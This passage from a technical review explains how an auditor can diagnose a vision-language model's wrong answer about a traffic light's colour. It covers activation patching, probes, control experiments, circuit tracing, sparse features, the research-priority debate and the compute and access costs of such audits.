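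Patching can show whether the lamp's tokens affect the answer. The auditor brightens the lamp until the model answers "red", then copies only the lamp's visual tokens from that run into the original run. If the answer becomes "red", the backbone can use clearer evidence from those tokens, which favours fixing the resolution or encoder. If the answer stays "green", the signal that changed the answer in the brightened run may lie partly in tokens outside the lamp.

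The model's answer may also be too coarse a measure of a patch's effect. Xu and colleagues measure the gap between the scores of two answers, which can change even when the top answer stays the same. Suppose "red" scores 4.0 and "green" 5.0 before a patch, and 4.5 and 4.6 after it. The model still answers "green", but the gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.1, so the patch had an effect.

Decoding "red" at the answer position does not prove that the model almost gave the right answer, since strengthening the decoded answer there had no effect in Zhang's experiments. The auditor can also test the output by asking for a word instead of a letter, or by reordering the options. If either change corrects the answer, the model probably had the colour information but failed to output it.

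A successful repair does not confirm the diagnosis, since increasing attention to the object also corrected some errors in which Veikherman and colleagues had detected no evidence. Their method also needs someone to mark the object's location first, so it is more useful for diagnosing errors than for fixing them in a deployed system.

### How the design changes the inspection points

The sequence above suits an encoder that does not receive the question. It can lose information about the red lamp, but it can't select the wrong light for the question. If the deployed system puts the question before the image, the visual tokens inside the backbone can also record which object the question is about, as Song and colleagues found. The auditor therefore has to run the tests with text and images in the same order as in the deployed system.

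An encoder that receives the question can itself select the wrong light. A probe on its patches may also pick up the word "red" from the question. Running the same photograph with a different question, and the same question with a grey picture, shows which information came from the photograph and which came from the question. The text encoder needs a separate check because it may have misidentified the light the question refers to.

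A model without a separate encoder has no encoder output to inspect, but an auditor can find the layers that act as an encoder by adapting Harwath and colleagues' test. The auditor places several different questions before the same picture and finds the layer where the visual tokens begin to differ from one question to another. If colour information is missing before that layer, this suggests a problem with visual training or patch size.

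In a generator, the auditor should begin with the prompt that the network actually received, since a rewriter may already have added a word such as "green". The intermediate pictures matter more than the last one because early denoising steps often determine the plan. In Lu and colleagues' maze tests, ThinkMorph's eight-step drawings led to the same moves as the full 49-step versions 65.8% of the time, while two full versions made from different noise led to matching moves 61.2% of the time. Later steps mostly added detail, so an auditor looking for the cause of a wrong route has to examine the early steps.

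### Controls for a sound audit

Almost any large change to a network's vectors will alter some answers. The traffic-light audit needs comparisons that rule out this and other simple explanations:

- Random directions of the same size as the edit show how much damage any edit would do. If the auditor switches off attention heads, the comparison should use random heads from similar layers.
- Wrong prompts show whether a readout depends on the question. Xu and colleagues also trained a readout on the question's tokens without an image, which measures how much the wording alone gives away.
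- Blanked images show which answers the model can guess. If it answers "green" to a grey picture, it may simply expect lights to be green.
- Swaps of the lamp's tokens, the background tokens and both together show where the signal is. With coloured squares, the order of objects was in strips that included the background.
- New combinations, such as a red light in an unusual position on an unfamiliar vehicle, show whether a repair taught the model about colour or about typical scenes.
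- Correctly answered photographs show whether a supposed fault is specific to errors. If "red" is equally weak in the visual tokens when the model gets the colour right, that weakness does not explain the mistake.

Testing only one kind of replacement can mislead, because the replacement itself may disrupt the model. Viveiros and colleagues tested a version of Monet that had 76% accuracy with its own latent vectors, 78% when the vectors were skipped, and 75% with vectors from an unrelated picture. Setting the vectors to zero lowered accuracy to 41%, evidently because the zeros disrupted the model rather than because it depended on the vectors. Similarly, replacing ThinkMorph's drawing with raw noise lowered accuracy on look-alike pictures by 8.3 points, although leaving out the drawing made no difference.

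Auditors should also derive their test directions from real pictures. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* warns that directions built without the model's normal image input can miss the vectors that carry the information, as happened with Chameleon-30B.

The scoring method needs checking as well. *VBVR-Pro* had six AI models grade the same generated videos twice at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, depending on the grader. Fixed rules that check colours, positions and moves gave identical scores each time.

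### Circuit tracing and sparse features

Probes and patches test one suspected explanation at a time. Circuit tracing instead tries to map the whole path from the input to an answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied it to Gemma-3-4B. They trained a transcoder for each layer of the language backbone. A transcoder is a substitute for the part of a layer that processes each position separately, and it expresses that part's work through a small number of active features. The method then estimates how much each feature contributes to a later one:

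contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

Suppose a trace of the traffic-light error shows a "red lamp" feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 towards the answer "red", so it contributes 0.6. An "open road" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.2 towards "green", so it contributes 0.8. If nothing else contributed, the model would answer "green" even though it had detected the red lamp.

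Yang and colleagues found something similar when a model counted the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. The model has features for visual counting, but strong features for an ordinary hand outweighed them and activated "five". The researchers attribute the error partly to the encoder's emphasis on "hand" and partly to competition inside the backbone.

For the traffic light, this method could suggest explanations the auditor had not thought of. It would be less useful for explaining why the model looked at the wrong light, because it holds attention patterns fixed. It also does not break the encoder down into features. The team interpreted image features with maps of the encoder's attention, which they say sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region. They tested their circuits on the model with substituted layers, not on the original, and judged the results by inspection. They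 also could not always distinguish features that carry out a calculation from those that represent its result.

Sparse autoencoders similarly express a layer's vectors as combinations of features. Strengthening several useful features together, as an auditor might do to repair a model, can lower its accuracy. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) edited features linked to one type of question in Qwen3-VL-8B, which raised accuracy on test pictures by 0.37 points. Editing them together with a second set of features linked to reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere with each other.

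The comparison does not establish that. Zhou's formula for an edit is

h′ = h + Σⱼ (λ − 1) zⱼ fⱼ

where zⱼ is a feature's activation and fⱼ its direction. The first edit used λ = 2, which doubles the features. The combined edit used λ = 0.5, chosen to match the size of the first, but by this formula it halves them. Weakening useful features should reduce accuracy whether or not they interfere. The practical warning still holds, since doubling the first set alone lowered accuracy in another model, InternVL3.5-8B, by 1.3 points. An auditor has to test a combined repair as a whole, and in each model.

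Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, give a more hopeful account based on attention heads. They assign a head to a skill, such as counting or judging position, only if it contributes more to that skill than to others. They also vary the answer format and the picture style, which helps exclude heads that only output the letter A. Across three VLMs, the effects of the heads they found were 14 to 25 points more specific to one skill than those of heads found by the best earlier method.

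One way to test whether skills combine is to disable two sets of attention heads on a task that needs both skills, and check whether this does more damage than disabling either set alone. Greater damage is useful evidence that both sets matter, but it does not show that one set passes its result to the other, because removing any two separate things that a task needs would have the same effect.

### Whether vision needs its own interpretability research

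In 2024, the release of a software library for studying vision transformers started an online argument about research priorities. The library's supporters considered work on vision crucial for safety because advanced systems would handle more than text. A sceptic replied that interpretability had not yet proved useful in any domain, so researchers should first show that it could work at all. The sceptic also saw little reason to expect methods that succeeded on language to fail on images. Others thought that images might teach researchers more. Image models can do impressive things while being much smaller than language models, and they use many visual concepts that have no names, which makes it harder for researchers to impose familiar categories on them.

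The newer studies give each side some support. Li and Li adapted a language-model method with only modest changes. Yang and colleagues also reused a language-model method, but found that images greatly increased the computation it required and produced many near-duplicate features. They suspect that VLMs may need transcoders of a different design.

Probing and patching have carried over well from text models, and most of the firm findings about VLMs come from them. Researchers would have missed some of those findings if they had used the methods exactly as they do on text. An ordinary linear probe can't detect that two patches belong to the same object, and replacing only an object's own tokens can miss the object's place in the order. Vision therefore needs its own experiments and controls, but so far there is little sign that it needs an entirely separate science. The sceptic's demand for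 practical use is harder to meet, since tracing the six-fingered hand produced a plausible explanation but not a tested repair.

### Costs and access

Simple probes take far less compute and labour than circuit tracing. Veikherman and colleagues' probe still worked well with a few dozen labelled examples per class. Training Yang and colleagues' transcoders, which circuit tracing relies on, took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips, or 480 chip-hours. Mapping the contributions for one simple question then took 20 minutes on one chip, and computing examples to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 hours. At that rate, tracing 100 traffic-light errors could take some 2,000 chip-hours, or fewer if the same features recur. Human experts then have to label and group the features. A sensible audit would start with image edits and probes, and save circuit tracing for errors that those methods fail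 to explain.

An outside auditor who can only submit pictures and read answers can blank the image, recolour other lights, enlarge the lamp, and change the order of the question and picture. These tests can show what the answer depends on, but not whether the projector lost the colour or the backbone didn't use it. If the auditor can also see the scores of possible answers, they can detect small effects.

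To locate the fault inside the model, the auditor needs permission to read and replace internal vectors, including the encoder's. The developer could grant this without handing over the weights by running the auditor's code on its own servers. The auditor also needs to know how the system resizes pictures and arranges the prompt. For an image generator, the auditor should also have access to rewritten prompts, intermediate pictures and the starting noise, in order to repeat a run and change one thing at a time.
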